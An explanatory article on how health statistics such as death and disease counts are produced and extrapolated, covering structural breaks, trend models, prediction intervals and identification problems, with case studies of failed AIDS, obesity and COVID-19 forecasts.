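# Extrapolating Health Statistics: Structural Breaks, Policy Effects and the Limits of Statistical Forecasts

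## Health statistics as time series

A health statistic, such as deaths per month, new tuberculosis cases per year or the share of adults who have diabetes, becomes a time series when an agency publishes it at regular intervals. Governments, insurers and researchers often need to forecast such a series, and the simplest way is univariate extrapolation, which uses only the series' own past values. The methods range from a straight line through the last few years to fairly elaborate models, but they all assume that whatever produced the past figures will keep working in the same way.

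The assumption can fail because the disease or people's exposure to it changes. It can also fail when the disease stays the same but doctors, coders and statistical offices change how they record, classify and count events. Few readers of a mortality table know how a death gets into it, so the process is worth tracing in full.

### From one death to a national figure

Suppose a woman in the United States dies at home in March 2024, apparently of a drug overdose. State law requires a death certificate. The funeral director usually starts the record and enters her personal details. Because the death looks unnatural, a medical examiner or coroner supplies the cause of death; if she had died of an illness under a doctor's care, the doctor would have done so. Robert Anderson, chief of mortality statistics at the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the part of the Centers for Disease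 Control and Prevention (CDC) that compiles the country's death figures, explained the procedure in CDC's *Death Certificates & The Process That Produces National Mortality Data* (2021). The certifier writes down a chain of causes, from the immediate one back to the underlying cause, the disease or injury that led to the others. If a patient with chronic lung disease dies of respiratory distress, the lung disease is the underlying cause, and the basic official statistics count the death under that disease.

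Certifiers have to use their judgement, and some use it better than others. Anderson gave the example of a certificate that listed only "acute kidney failure", which is probably true but leaves out whatever damaged the kidneys. Others list "drug overdose" without naming the drug. NCHS cannot afford to have an expert review every certificate, so it generally has to use them as it receives them.

The medical examiner needs toxicology results for the woman, and meanwhile files her death certificate with the cause "pending investigation". About 5% of death records have a pending cause when they first reach NCHS, according to CDC's *Quarterly Provisional Estimates for Selected Indicators of Mortality, 2022–Quarter 4, 2023*. NCHS therefore learns quickly that she has died, but may wait three to six months to learn why. Cisewski, Ahmad and Rossen (2025), in *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data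 by Jurisdiction and Selected Causes of Death*, measured such delays for 2023 by comparing weekly snapshots of the national database with the final file. Eight weeks after death, 97.3% of all records were available for analysis, but only 26.1% of overdose death records were.

After a state registers a death and sends on the record, NCHS translates the certifier's words into codes from the International Classification of Diseases, tenth revision (ICD-10). For deaths from 2022 onward it has used a new system, which CDC's *MedCoder* describes. A machine-learning model trained on several years of coded deaths assigns codes to the common causes, and fixed rules from the old system then select the underlying cause. According to a second government description, also titled *MedCoder*, the share of deaths that need no manual coding rose from 70–75% to over 85%. A change like this takes effect across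 the whole country at once, so if it moved even a small share of deaths from one code to another, the series for both causes would shift in the same year.

NCHS publishes provisional figures while records are still coming in. It closes each year's file the following July or August, according to CDC's *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts*, and then reviews it. The woman's death is one of the 3,072,666 counted in *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, twenty-two months after she died.

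### Counts, rates and standardised rates

That total is a count. Planners need counts, since hospitals have to treat actual patients, but a count rises when a population grows or grows older, even if nobody's health has changed. A death rate removes the effect of size: it is the number of deaths divided by the population, usually per 100,000 people. An age-standardised rate (American agencies say "age-adjusted") removes the effect of ageing as well. The statistician calculates the death rate in each age group, multiplies it by that group's share of a fixed standard population, and adds up the results:

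age-standardised rate = Σ (standard share of age group × deaths in age group ÷ people in age group)

Suppose two towns each have annual death rates of 100 per 100,000 among younger people and 5,000 per 100,000 among older people. If older people make up 10% of one town and 20% of the other, the towns' crude death rates are 590 and 1,080 per 100,000. With a standard population in which 15% are older, both towns have an age-standardised rate of 835, which correctly shows that neither is less healthy than the other.

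Death counts and age-adjusted death rates can move in opposite directions. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports that deaths rose from 3,072,666 in 2024 to a provisional 3,094,593 in 2025, while the age-adjusted rate fell by 4.6%, from 722.1 to 689.2, the lowest on record. Most of the additional deaths were among people over 65, a group that is growing.

Part of that record fall may come from a change in the population estimates used to calculate death rates. Ahmad and colleagues caution that the Census Bureau changed its estimation method between the two years. Among Americans of more than one race, deaths rose slightly, from 16,782 to 17,082, yet the age-adjusted rate dropped from 333.9 to 187.3. Older people affect the national rate far more. Dividing deaths by the published death rates implies that the population aged 85 and over grew by about 9%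 from 2024 to 2025, compared with about 4% the year before. Actual growth is unlikely to have more than doubled in a year. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), which uses a different standard population, shows almost no fall, from 775.6 in 2024 to 774.2 in 2025, although its 2025 figure is based on only part of a year's data. Mortality may well have improved in 2025, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

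Disease statistics can measure incidence, the number of new cases in a period, or prevalence, the number of people who have the condition at a given moment. Worldwide tuberculosis incidence fell from 131 new cases per 100,000 people in 2024 to 129 in 2025, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026). When a condition is fairly rare and stable, prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by average duration. For example, 100 new cases per 100,000 people a year, each lasting ten years, give about 1,000 people per 100,000 living with the disease. A treatment that keeps patients alive without curing them can therefore raise prevalence while incidence is falling, as happened with HIV. Someone who extrapolates prevalence alone could mistake longer survival for a worsening epidemic.

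### Recorded events and true events

Every published series contains only the events that somebody noticed, reported and classified. A simple identity expresses this:

**recorded events = true events × ascertainment**

Ascertainment is the share of true events that a statistical system records. Countries in the WHO's European Region reported 161,569 new and relapse cases of tuberculosis in 2024, while the WHO estimated that 204,000 people fell ill, according to UNRIC's *The European Region misses 1 in 5 TB cases* (2026). Ascertainment was therefore about 79%. Globally, 8.3 million people were newly diagnosed in 2024, about 78% of those who fell ill, according to WHO's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges* (2025).

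If European health services found 90% of cases the next year and the same number of people fell ill, reports would rise by 14%, to about 183,600. A reader who had only the reported series could not distinguish this from a real outbreak. The identity alone does not supply the missing number, because nobody observes the true total directly. The WHO's 204,000 is an estimate, and an error in it causes an error in the estimate of ascertainment.

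Deaths are easier to count than infections. American law requires every death to be registered, so ascertainment of total deaths is close to 100% once the late records are in. For a particular cause it can be much lower, since a death with a vague certificate may be recorded under another cause. Ascertainment can also exceed 100% if deaths from other causes are wrongly recorded under the one being counted. It also depends on how long after the death it is measured. For overdose deaths in 2023, it was 26% after eight weeks and 70% after sixteen.

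### Trends, breaks and pulses

A trend is the persistent direction of a series, such as a fall of twenty deaths a year. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the series, so past patterns become a poor guide to the future. The two kinds that matter most here are level shifts (called location shifts in econometrics), in which the series moves to a new average level, and slope changes, in which its rate of growth or decline changes. A pulse is a temporary disturbance, after which the series returns to its former path. The table gives invented figures for yearly deaths from one disease.

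| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 1,000 | 980 | 960 | 940 | 920 | Deaths fall by 20 a year |
| Level shift | 1,000 | 980 | 1,060 | 1,040 | 1,020 | Deaths jump by 100 and stay that much higher |
| Slope change | 1,000 | 980 | 960 | 950 | 940 | The yearly fall shrinks from 20 to 10 |
| Pulse | 1,000 | 980 | 1,060 | 940 | 920 | Deaths are 100 higher for one year only |

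The level shift and the pulse are identical through year 3, so a forecaster at that point cannot tell from the series whether the next figure will be nearer 1,040 or 940. The slope change does not appear until year 4, and even then the year-to-year variation in real data would probably hide a difference of ten deaths. The identity also applies to each row, so a jump of 100 could come from the disease or from a new test that finds cases doctors used to miss.

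The gap of 100 deaths in year 3 is measured against a baseline, or counterfactual, which is the path a series is assumed to have followed without a given event. Here the baseline is the first row, which is known because the figures are invented. In practice, nobody observes the baseline after the event, so analysts usually construct it by extrapolating from the years before.

A vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date, before later revisions. Ahmad and colleagues used the records that NCHS had received by May 10, 2026, so the final count of deaths for 2025 will probably be a little higher. Even a final file is a vintage, because states keep sending corrections after NCHS closes it. NCHS adds these corrections to its internal database but not to the published file. It adjusts its recent overdose counts for late reports. A fair test of a forecasting method has to use the vintage that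 forecasters had at the time.

### Why agencies extrapolate

Health ministries set next year's drug budget before they know how many patients there will be, and hospital managers decide on new beds years before the beds are needed. Pension funds need to estimate how long their members will live. Judging a policy by its results also requires extrapolation, even if nobody is interested in forecasting the future, because the results have to be compared with an estimate of what would have happened without the policy.

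The trustees of Social Security, the US public pension system, publish one of the longest such projections every year. For their 2026 report, the actuaries calculated the trend in death rates from 2009 to 2024 by age group, sex and cause of death. They left out 2020 through 2023, treating the pandemic as a pulse in the sense used above. The trends supply only the starting rates of decline. The rates then move quickly toward "ultimate" rates, which the trustees choose by age group and cause and apply from 2050 onward, so most of the path to 2100 rests on judgement about the distant future rather than on extrapolation.

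The trustees do this for three scenarios. The intermediate scenario starts from the measured trends, the low-cost scenario from half of them, and the high-cost scenario from 1.5 times those trends. Slower declines in death rates lower costs because pensioners collect benefits for fewer years. Between 2025 and 2100 the age-sex-adjusted death rate falls on average by 0.25%, 0.73% and 1.28% a year in the low-cost, intermediate and high-cost scenarios, which leaves it about 17%, 42% and 62% below today's level.

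Demographers call such figures projections. A projection gives what would happen if stated assumptions held, whereas a forecast gives what will happen. The trustees write that their estimates are "not specific predictions", but they also call the intermediate assumptions their best estimate, which makes the resulting figures hard to tell from a forecast. The distinction matters when the figures turn out wrong, because the maker of a projection, unlike a forecaster, can reply that the assumptions did not hold. That reply is fair only if readers could see the assumptions and knew how much depended on them.

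These projections depend a good deal on which years the regressions include. Projected death rates are slightly higher in the 2026 report than in the 2025 report. In a slide presentation, the Social Security Administration (2026) attributed this to the inclusion of data for 2024, the first year after the excluded pandemic period.

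## How trend methods extrapolate, and why the choice of curve matters

Anyone who extends a series has to decide which feature of its past will persist, such as the average yearly change or the percentage growth. This choice barely affects a forecast one year ahead but largely determines one twenty years ahead. Suppose, for example, that a disease kills 100, 125, 135, 155 and 185 people in five successive years.

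### One series, several rules

The simplest rule adds the average yearly change to the last figure. Deaths rose by 85 over four intervals, or 21.25 a year, so the forecast for year 6 is about 206 and the forecast for year 15 is 398. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift, and write it as

y(t) = y(t−1) + d + e(t)

where d is the drift and e(t) is a random shock that averages zero. Kushnarev (2025), in *25 Spring 439/639 TSA*, a set of lecture notes, gives the forecast h years ahead as the last figure plus h times the drift. The yearly changes add up to the last figure minus the first, so the estimated drift depends on those two figures alone. Nau, in *Notes on the random walk model*, warns that it is very sensitive to the amount of history used. Here, leaving out the first year lowers the drift to 20, and using only the last two changes raises it to 25.

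A linear trend uses all five figures. The forecaster finds the straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors, here 80 + 20t, and reads off 380 for year 15. The forecast starts from the line's value for year 5, 180, rather than the 185 deaths that occurred.

The forecaster fits a log-linear trend by drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the figures, which makes the percentage growth constant. The fitted growth is 15.6% a year, which gives 777 for year 15. A log-linear trend suits quantities that multiply, as infections do early in an epidemic. US overdose deaths followed such a curve closely for almost four decades. It also suits falling death rates, because an exponential decline never goes below zero.

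A damped trend shrinks the yearly increase by a constant factor φ (phi), between 0 and 1:

forecast h years ahead = ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × b

Here ℓ is the current level and b the current yearly increase. In practice forecasters estimate both by exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent years the most weight. As a simple example, if ℓ = 185, b = 20 and φ = 0.9, the yearly increases are 18, 16.2, 14.6 and so on, and the forecast levels off at ℓ + φb/(1−φ), or 365. With φ = 0.8 it would level off at 265. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook chapter *Trend methods* notes that φ is rarely below 0.8 in practice, because smaller values damp the trend very strongly.

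ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models are a family with three settings, p, d and q. The forecaster takes year-to-year changes d times, then predicts the next value of the resulting series from its p latest values and the q latest forecast errors. A random walk with drift is the member with settings (0,1,0) plus a drift term, as R Documentation's *rwf {forecast}* notes. Suppose instead that p is 1 and that half of any departure from the average change carries over to the next year. The last change was 30, which is 8.75 above average, so the next should be about 4.4 above average and the one after that about 2.2. By year 15 the forecast is 406, only 9 deaths above the plain random walk with drift. The effect of recent changes fades, so the long-run forecast depends mostly on d. If d is 2, p and q are 0 and there is no constant, the latest rise of 30 repeats every year and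 the forecast for year 15 is 485.

| Method | What persists | Year 6 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped trend (φ = 0.9) | A shrinking yearly increase | 203 | 259 | 302 | 343 |
| Linear trend | The slope of the fitted line | 200 | 280 | 380 | 580 |
| Random walk with drift | The average change since year 1 | 206 | 291 | 398 | 610 |
| ARIMA (1,1,0) with drift | The average change, plus a fading effect of the last one | 211 | 300 | 406 | 619 |
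| Log-linear trend | Percentage growth | 211 | 377 | 777 | about 3,300 |

The straight line and the exponential curve both miss the five known figures by three or four deaths on average, so the fit to those figures is no basis for choosing between them. Yet by year 25, one forecast is more than five times the other.

### The Lee–Carter model

Mortality forecasters have one series for each age group. Extending each separately can produce nonsense, such as a future in which people of 60 die at higher rates than people of 70. In 1992 the American demographers Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter proposed a model that ties the ages together:

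ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t) + error

The left side is the logarithm of the death rate at age x in year t. The age pattern a(x) is the average log death rate at that age over the whole period. The time index k(t) is a single number for each year that falls as mortality improves, and the age sensitivity b(x) is how much the log rate at age x changes when the index moves. Different values of these terms can give the same results. For example, doubling every b and halving every k changes nothing. The modeller therefore makes the b values sum to 1 and the k values sum to 0. A standard matrix technique, singular value decomposition, then finds the b and k values that best fit the table of death rates. Lee and Carter also adjusted each year's k so that the model reproduced that year's total deaths.

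To forecast, the modeller keeps a and b fixed and extends k as a random walk with drift. Suppose there are only two age groups, with death rates of 10 and 100 per 1,000 and sensitivities of 0.7 and 0.3, and that k falls by 0.02 a year. After ten years k is 0.2 lower. The younger group's log rate has fallen by 0.14, so its death rate is 8.7 per 1,000. The older group's log rate has fallen by 0.06, so its death rate is 94.2 per 1,000.

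The model therefore projects a whole mortality table from one drift. Like any such estimate, that drift depends on the first and last years of the data, so a pandemic year at the end would distort it badly. The sensitivities are also fixed, so if medical progress moves from heart attacks at 60 to frailty at 85, the model will still assign most of the improvement to the younger group.

### What a prediction interval covers

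Forecasters usually publish a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future figure with a stated probability, most often 95%. For a random walk with drift, the forecast error after h years is the sum of h yearly shocks, so its variance is h times the variance of one shock. In the example, the yearly changes were 25, 10, 20 and 30, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The 95% interval is therefore about ±17 deaths for year 6 and ±53 for year 15, or 345 to 450 deaths in year 15.

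That interval accounts only for the noise. Hitchcock's *STAT 520* lecture slides construct intervals for ARIMA models this way, treating the estimated parameters as the true ones. But four yearly changes give only a rough estimate of the drift, and an error in the drift grows with every year ahead. Including this uncertainty widens the interval for year 15 to ±99. The standard deviation is also estimated from only four numbers, and the usual small-sample correction widens the interval further to ±161, or 237 to 558 deaths. Both adjustments would be smaller with more data.

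The exponential forecast for the same year, 777, lies outside even the widest of these ranges. All of them are calculated as if the series were certainly a random walk with constant drift. The straight-line model gives a still narrower range, because it assumes that deaths scatter around a fixed line. The noise then does not accumulate, and the noise-only interval is ±11 at any distance. The same five figures therefore support an interval for year 15 of ±11 or ±53, depending on a choice of model that cannot be made from the data. None of these intervals allows for a future break, because the size of past shocks is no guide to the effect of a drug that nobody has invented yet.

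### AIDS and the bell curve

Extrapolations of the early AIDS epidemic in the United States show how much the choice of curve can matter. Rothenberg (1993), in *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, extended the national case counts up to December 1984 to the end of 1992. A straight line gave 11,068 cases in total, and an exponential curve gave 9,311,202. The provisional count was 284,840, so the straight line was about 26 times too low and the exponential about 33 times too high. Rothenberg chose these two curves to make a point, and added that more careful forecasters had done better. Five extrapolations from the early to mid 1980s, using quadratic, cubic and S-shaped logistic formulas, gave between 185,000 and 324,000 cases through 1991, against 230,941 reported. These results were respectable, although the highest was 75% above the lowest.

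In 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California instead applied Farr's law to the annual AIDS cases from 1982 to 1987. The law, which dates from 1840, holds that epidemics rise and fall symmetrically along a normal, bell-shaped curve. According to The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990), they projected a peak of 21,978 new cases in 1988, a fall to 921 in 1995, and about 200,000 cases in all.

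On a bell curve, the ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's shrinks by a constant factor. *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura, 2007) gives that factor as 0.8647. The forecast for 1988 is 1.137 times the 19,333 cases of 1987. The next ratio is 1.137 × 0.8647 = 0.983, which gives 21,604 cases for 1989, and the one after that is 0.850, which gives 18,363 for 1990. Repeating the calculation for five more years gives about 920 cases in 1995. Assuming a constant factor below 1 guarantees that the forecast will peak and then collapse.

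Growth was slowing in percentage terms, but that is also true of any series that rises by the same number each year or follows a cubic curve, and neither of those ever turns down. The six annual figures were therefore not enough to tell whether the series would peak or keep rising. The journal published the forecast alongside two critical editorials. Its editor, George Lundberg, defended publishing it by saying there was "at least a possibility that this historic approach could be right".

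There was already good reason to doubt the forecast when the paper came out in March 1990. Adding its figures for 1988 and 1989 to the 50,352 cases reported by the end of 1987 gives about 94,000, but CDC had received 121,645 reports by January 1990. (Adding the yearly figures through 1995 gives only about 142,000, so the forecast total of 200,000 must include some further allowance.) Nishiura's objection is stronger. A survey from the late 1980s implied that the number of Americans already carrying HIV was about five times the total number of AIDS cases the curve predicted, and most of those carriers would eventually fall ill.

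CDC's *First 500,000 AIDS Cases* records 501,310 cases by October 1995. Part of the excess over the forecast arose because CDC widened its definition of AIDS in late 1987 and again in 1993, but the count had passed 250,000 by the end of 1992, before the second change. CDC estimated 62,600 new cases for 1995 alone, according to Oncology NEWS International's *CDC Reports Most Recent AIDS Figures* (1996). That is 68 times the forecast. When new cases fell in 1996, CDC's *Trends in AIDS Incidence* attributed the decline to HIV therapies that slowed the disease.

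Back-calculation, which uses more than the shape of the curve, did better. The analyst infers past infections from the AIDS cases seen so far and the known delay between infection and illness, then projects the cases still to come. Rothenberg cites a 1991 forecast of this kind by the statistician Ron Brookmeyer, who expected a plateau from 1991 to 1995. New cases actually rose by less than 5% a year from 1992 through 1995.

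### A straight line to 100%

Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Will all Americans become overweight or obese?*, went wrong in the opposite direction, by extending a rise that slowed. They fitted straight lines to 1970s to 2004 data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), in which examiners weigh and measure a sample of Americans. They projected that by 2030, 86.3% of adults would be overweight or obese and 51.1% would be obese, and that by 2048 every adult would be overweight or obese.

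The first and last of these figures imply a rise of about 0.76 percentage points a year. A straight line that continues this rise from roughly 66% in 2004 passes 100% soon after 2048, so it must be wrong by then, if not earlier. Analysts can avoid this by fitting a logistic curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling. A logistic curve with the same level and slope in 2004 reaches about 90% in 2048, but no survey in 2004 could have distinguished it from the straight line.

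The rise slowed much earlier than either curve projected. The straight line gives a prevalence of overweight or obesity of about 77% in 2018, while the measured prevalence in NHANES was about 73% in 2017–2018. Obesity alone was 41.9% in the survey round that ended in March 2020 and 40.3% in the round from August 2021 to August 2023, a difference within sampling error. It would have to rise by more than a percentage point a year to reach 51.1% by 2030.

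The survey data up to 2004 also could not have reflected the effect of semaglutide, which American regulators approved for weight loss in June 2021. The drug imitates the gut hormone GLP-1 and reduces appetite. Few people were taking it when the 2021–2023 survey began, so it probably explains little of the plateau, but it may turn the plateau into a decline in later years.

Wang and colleagues stated that they aimed to illustrate the burden "if current trends continue". Their work is therefore a projection, and it can still serve as a warning even though its end point is impossible. But the year 2048 depends entirely on the choice of a straight line.

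### The IHME forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

In March 2020 American hospitals needed to know how many beds and ventilators the coming weeks would require. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, answered with a curve. It worked from deaths because testing was so patchy that case counts depended heavily on ascertainment. For each state it fitted cumulative deaths per head to the formula

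D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

where p is the final total, β the day on which deaths peak, and α the speed of the rise. The function erf is the S-shaped running total of a bell curve, so daily deaths rise and fall symmetrically, as in Farr's law. Only Wuhan's epidemic had run its full course, and the team relied on it for the effect of social distancing on the height and timing of the peak. On 26 March IHME forecast about 81,000 American deaths by August, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000, provided that every state adopted strict distancing and kept it.

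*Caution Warranted* (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, 2020) made the main criticism within three weeks. It argued that several curves fit the early part of an epidemic equally well but imply different durations and totals, and that China had imposed far stricter measures than other countries were likely to. It also noted that the published ranges did not account for errors in the death counts, a wrong choice of curve, or wrong assumptions about when distancing began and how well it worked. The forecast for New York State had already jumped from 10,243 deaths to 15,546 in three days. By early May it was 32,132, above the upper limit of both earlier ranges.

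*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) tested IHME's 95% intervals by comparing its next-day forecasts with the deaths each state reported. If the intervals had been right, about 5% of states should have fallen outside them. Between 30 March and 2 April, the share was 51% to 76%. Some of this may reflect irregular reporting, because most misses were too high on one day and too low on the next. In April far more states fell inside the intervals, but Marchant and colleagues found that this was mainly because IHME had widened them, and that the central forecasts were no more accurate.

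IHME's central forecast fell to about 60,000 deaths in early April, and the United States passed that number on 29 April, according to a Cato Institute commentary. IHME's forecast that day was 72,433 deaths by 4 August, with an upper limit of 115,000. Five days later the country had recorded around 68,000, according to The Jakarta Post's *Virus model sees near doubling of US deaths* (2020). At that pace, about 1,600 deaths a day, the total would pass the 4 August forecast in less than three days.

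On 4 May, IHME (2020) replaced the method with one that joined the curve to a transmission model, in which infections depend on contact between people, and raised its forecast to 134,475 deaths, with a range of 95,092 to 242,890. In *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States more than doubled* (2020), Emmanuela Gakidou, one of the lead modellers, attributed the increase mainly to many states ending strict distancing. That explains the higher summer forecast but not the failure in early May, since most people who died that week had caught the virus before their states reopened. The symmetrical curve is the likelier cause of that failure. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* notes that in places past their peak, such as Spain, deaths fell more slowly than the curve implied. IHME had tried to fix this in April by mixing several curves so that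 the decline did not have to mirror the rise, as described in *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020).

The recorded toll passed 150,000 at the end of July. That was inside the range IHME published in March, when it had little data, but well outside the range it published on 29 April, when it had another month of data. The extra data had narrowed the interval around a curve of the wrong shape. On the first days Marchant and colleagues could test the new model, only 23% to 55% of states had death counts inside its next-day intervals, and most of the misses were overestimates.

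### What forecasting competitions have found

A good fit to past data is a poor guide to forecast accuracy, so researchers have compared methods on figures held back from the forecaster. Gardner and McKenzie (1985) introduced the damped trend and tested it on 1,001 series that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues had assembled for a forecasting competition. It was more accurate than smoothing with a linear trend, particularly at long horizons, and compared well with much more complicated models. A later paper, *Why the damped trend works*, quotes a 2008 review that called it a "benchmark forecasting method for all others to beat".

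A simple argument supports damping. Suppose a trend has a probability φ of continuing each year and otherwise ends. After h years the expected yearly increase is φʰ times today's, which is the damped-trend formula. Extending the trend in full assumes that it is certain to continue.

The 1,001 series were mostly business, industrial, economic and demographic, and the forecasts extended at most six years ahead for yearly data and eighteen months for monthly data. Cancer death rates and the number of people with diabetes behave in a broadly similar way, so the result probably applies to them over those periods. It does not cover projections 44 years ahead or the first weeks of an epidemic, when growth compounds daily and people change their behaviour in response.

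Damping a trend still requires judgement. A damped trend from 2004 with φ = 0.9 would have taken the share of American adults who were overweight or obese from 66% towards a ceiling of about 73%, very close to what the 2017–2018 survey found. With φ = 0.95, the ceiling would have been 81%. With any value of φ, the forecast would have kept rising towards its ceiling, with no allowance for a drug that could lower the share.

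## Why one series cannot tell a trend from a policy or a change in counting

Choosing a curve determines how a forecast continues a series, but it does not explain the series. Two forecasters can agree on every past figure and still expect different futures if one believes a disease has stopped spreading and the other believes laboratories have stopped testing for it. Econometricians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data and collecting more of the same data would not show which is right.

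### Three stories about the same figures

Suppose a country records 1,000 cases of a disease in year 0. The count grows by 5% a year for ten years, to 1,629, and stays there through year 13. The health ministry wants a forecast for year 18, but its advisers disagree about why the count stopped growing.

Story A is that growth has ended, perhaps because people have changed their habits for good. The forecast is 1,629.

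In Story B, the ministry phased in a prevention programme from year 11 to year 13, and each expansion prevented enough cases to cancel that year's growth. The programme now reaches everyone it can. It will keep preventing about 14% of cases, but it cannot expand further to offset the underlying growth, so cases rise by 5% a year again and reach 2,079.

In Story C, true cases kept growing and reached 1,886 in year 13. Laboratories cut back their testing, so the share of true cases counted fell from 100% in year 10 to 95%, 91% and 86% in the next three years. The ministry has already paid for full testing from year 14, so the count will jump to 1,980 that year and reach 2,407 by year 18.

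| Story | True cases, year 13 | Recorded cases, year 13 | Recorded cases, year 14 | Recorded cases, year 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: growth has ended | 1,629 | 1,629 | 1,629 | 1,629 |
| B: a programme cancelled the growth | 1,629 | 1,629 | 1,710 | 2,079 |
| C: laboratories missed cases | 1,886 | 1,629 | 1,980 | 2,407 |

All three explanations fit the fourteen recorded figures exactly, but the highest forecast is 48% above the lowest. A random walk with drift gives 1,871, which matches none of the three forecasts.

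In stories B and C, two opposite movements cancel for three years running, which need not be a coincidence. If laboratories can confirm only about 1,630 cases a year, the count cannot rise above that however fast the disease spreads. Demand for COVID-19 tests in England at times exceeded supply, according to *Omicron SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England during February 2022*. Ministries also tend to expand a programme until cases stop rising. Real counts fluctuate, so the two movements need to cancel only roughly. The recent fall in US drug overdose deaths has rival explanations of this sort.

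### One equation, two unknowns

In logarithms, the identity that links recorded cases to true cases becomes a sum:

log recorded cases = log true cases + log ascertainment

Each year gives one equation with two unknowns, the true figure and the ascertainment, so fourteen years give fourteen equations with twenty-eight unknowns. Raising the assumed true figure for any year and lowering that year's ascertainment to match leaves the record unchanged. A flat record can come from a stable disease and steady counting, a growing disease and worsening counting, or a shrinking disease that doctors are getting better at finding.

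The effect of a policy raises the same difficulty:

effect = observed cases − baseline

There were 1,629 observed cases in year 13. If cases would have kept growing by 5% a year without the programme, the baseline is 1,886 and the programme prevented 257 cases that year. If they would have stayed flat, it prevented none. If they would have started falling by 5% a year, the baseline is 1,397 and the programme apparently added 232 cases. The series cannot rule out any of these baselines.

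*Evaluating the Health Impact of Large-Scale Public Policy Changes* examines whether California's Proposition 99, which raised tobacco taxes, caused a decline in smoking-related disease or whether the decline continued an existing cultural trend. A graph of disease rates in California fits both explanations.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Monthly counts would give the ministry 168 figures instead of fourteen. But each month has its own true count and its own ascertainment, so the number of unknowns would grow as fast as the number of equations. With another fifty years of earlier records, the ministry could measure the 5% growth more precisely but would learn nothing more about years 11 to 13. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, the economist Charles Manski (1992) made the general point that larger samples make existing inferences more precise but do not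 allow new kinds of inference.

Goodness of fit cannot distinguish between these explanations either, because they imply identical figures up to year 13 and differ only afterwards. Future values always lie outside the observed range of a time series, which statisticians call being "off the support" of the data. A model's errors within that range can be seen in the data, but Manski points out that no test on the existing data can detect a failure outside it.

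Some scientists break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation, which here would be that growth has ended. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He also asks whether choosing by simplicity leads to good decisions. It may not for the ministry, which has to order medicine for either 1,629 or 2,407 patients. A shortage would do the same harm however simple the explanation that led to it.

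A more flexible model can fit more shapes, but how it divides the record between disease and counting then depends on its assumptions. In Catalonia, recorded cases of genital warts rose between 2009 and 2016. *Quantifying the under-reporting of genital warts cases* (2020) attributes the increase mainly to better reporting, estimating that the frequency of under-reporting fell from about 95% to around 21%. This may well be right, but the model could produce this result only because it allowed reporting to change over time. A model with constant reporting would have had to attribute the same rise to the disease.

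An outbreak slows as it runs out of people to infect, but in a standard epidemic model the timing of the slowdown does not reveal how many infections went unrecorded, as Mielke and Christiansen (2023) proved in *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*. Suppose one town has 100,000 susceptible people and records half of its infections. A second town records every infection, but it has only 50,000 susceptible people, transmission between any two people is twice as likely, and each infection is twice as likely to lead to hospital. Both towns would report the same new cases, admissions and number of hospital patients every day, even after the peak.

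The proof does not extend to arbitrarily low ascertainment, because the implied number of infected people cannot exceed the population. The equivalence also fails once reinfections become common, so a long epidemic might eventually provide some information about ascertainment. But Mielke and Christiansen assumed constant ascertainment, and in practice it changes. Denmark, for example, carried out one-thirtieth as many PCR tests in autumn 2022 as a year earlier.

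Waiting helps with the forecast, because the three stories lead to different counts from year 14. If ordinary year-to-year variation is around 40 cases, a count near 1,980 would immediately rule out the first two, but distinguishing 1,629 from 1,710 might take another year or two. Waiting helps less with the explanation, because different causes can produce the same counts. If the ministry cancelled the programme in story B and its whole effect vanished, recorded cases would jump to 1,980 and reach 2,407 by year 18, as they do when laboratories resume full testing.

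### Information that breaks the tie

The ministry can narrow the possibilities without new data by making assumptions about ascertainment. Suppose experts are sure only that the system found between 80% and 100% of cases every year. True cases in year 13 then numbered between 1,629 and 2,036, and had changed since year 10 by anything from a 20% fall to a 25% rise. If the experts also accept that ascertainment changed by no more than a twentieth over the three years, the change in true cases was at most about 5% in either direction, which rules out story C. The second assumption gives a stronger conclusion but a less credible one, a trade-off that Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*.

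Outside information can do better, and the most direct kind is a second series with different errors. During the pandemic, Britain's Office for National Statistics tested people in randomly chosen households whether or not they had symptoms. *Inferring community transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in the United Kingdom* explains that the resulting estimates therefore did not depend on who sought a test or whether tests were available. The survey suggested that about 0.25% of people in England would have tested positive in a given fortnight between late April and late May 2020, and 0.03% by early July. *The local burden of disease during the first wave* compared these percentages with case counts to estimate what share of infections the testing system was finding.

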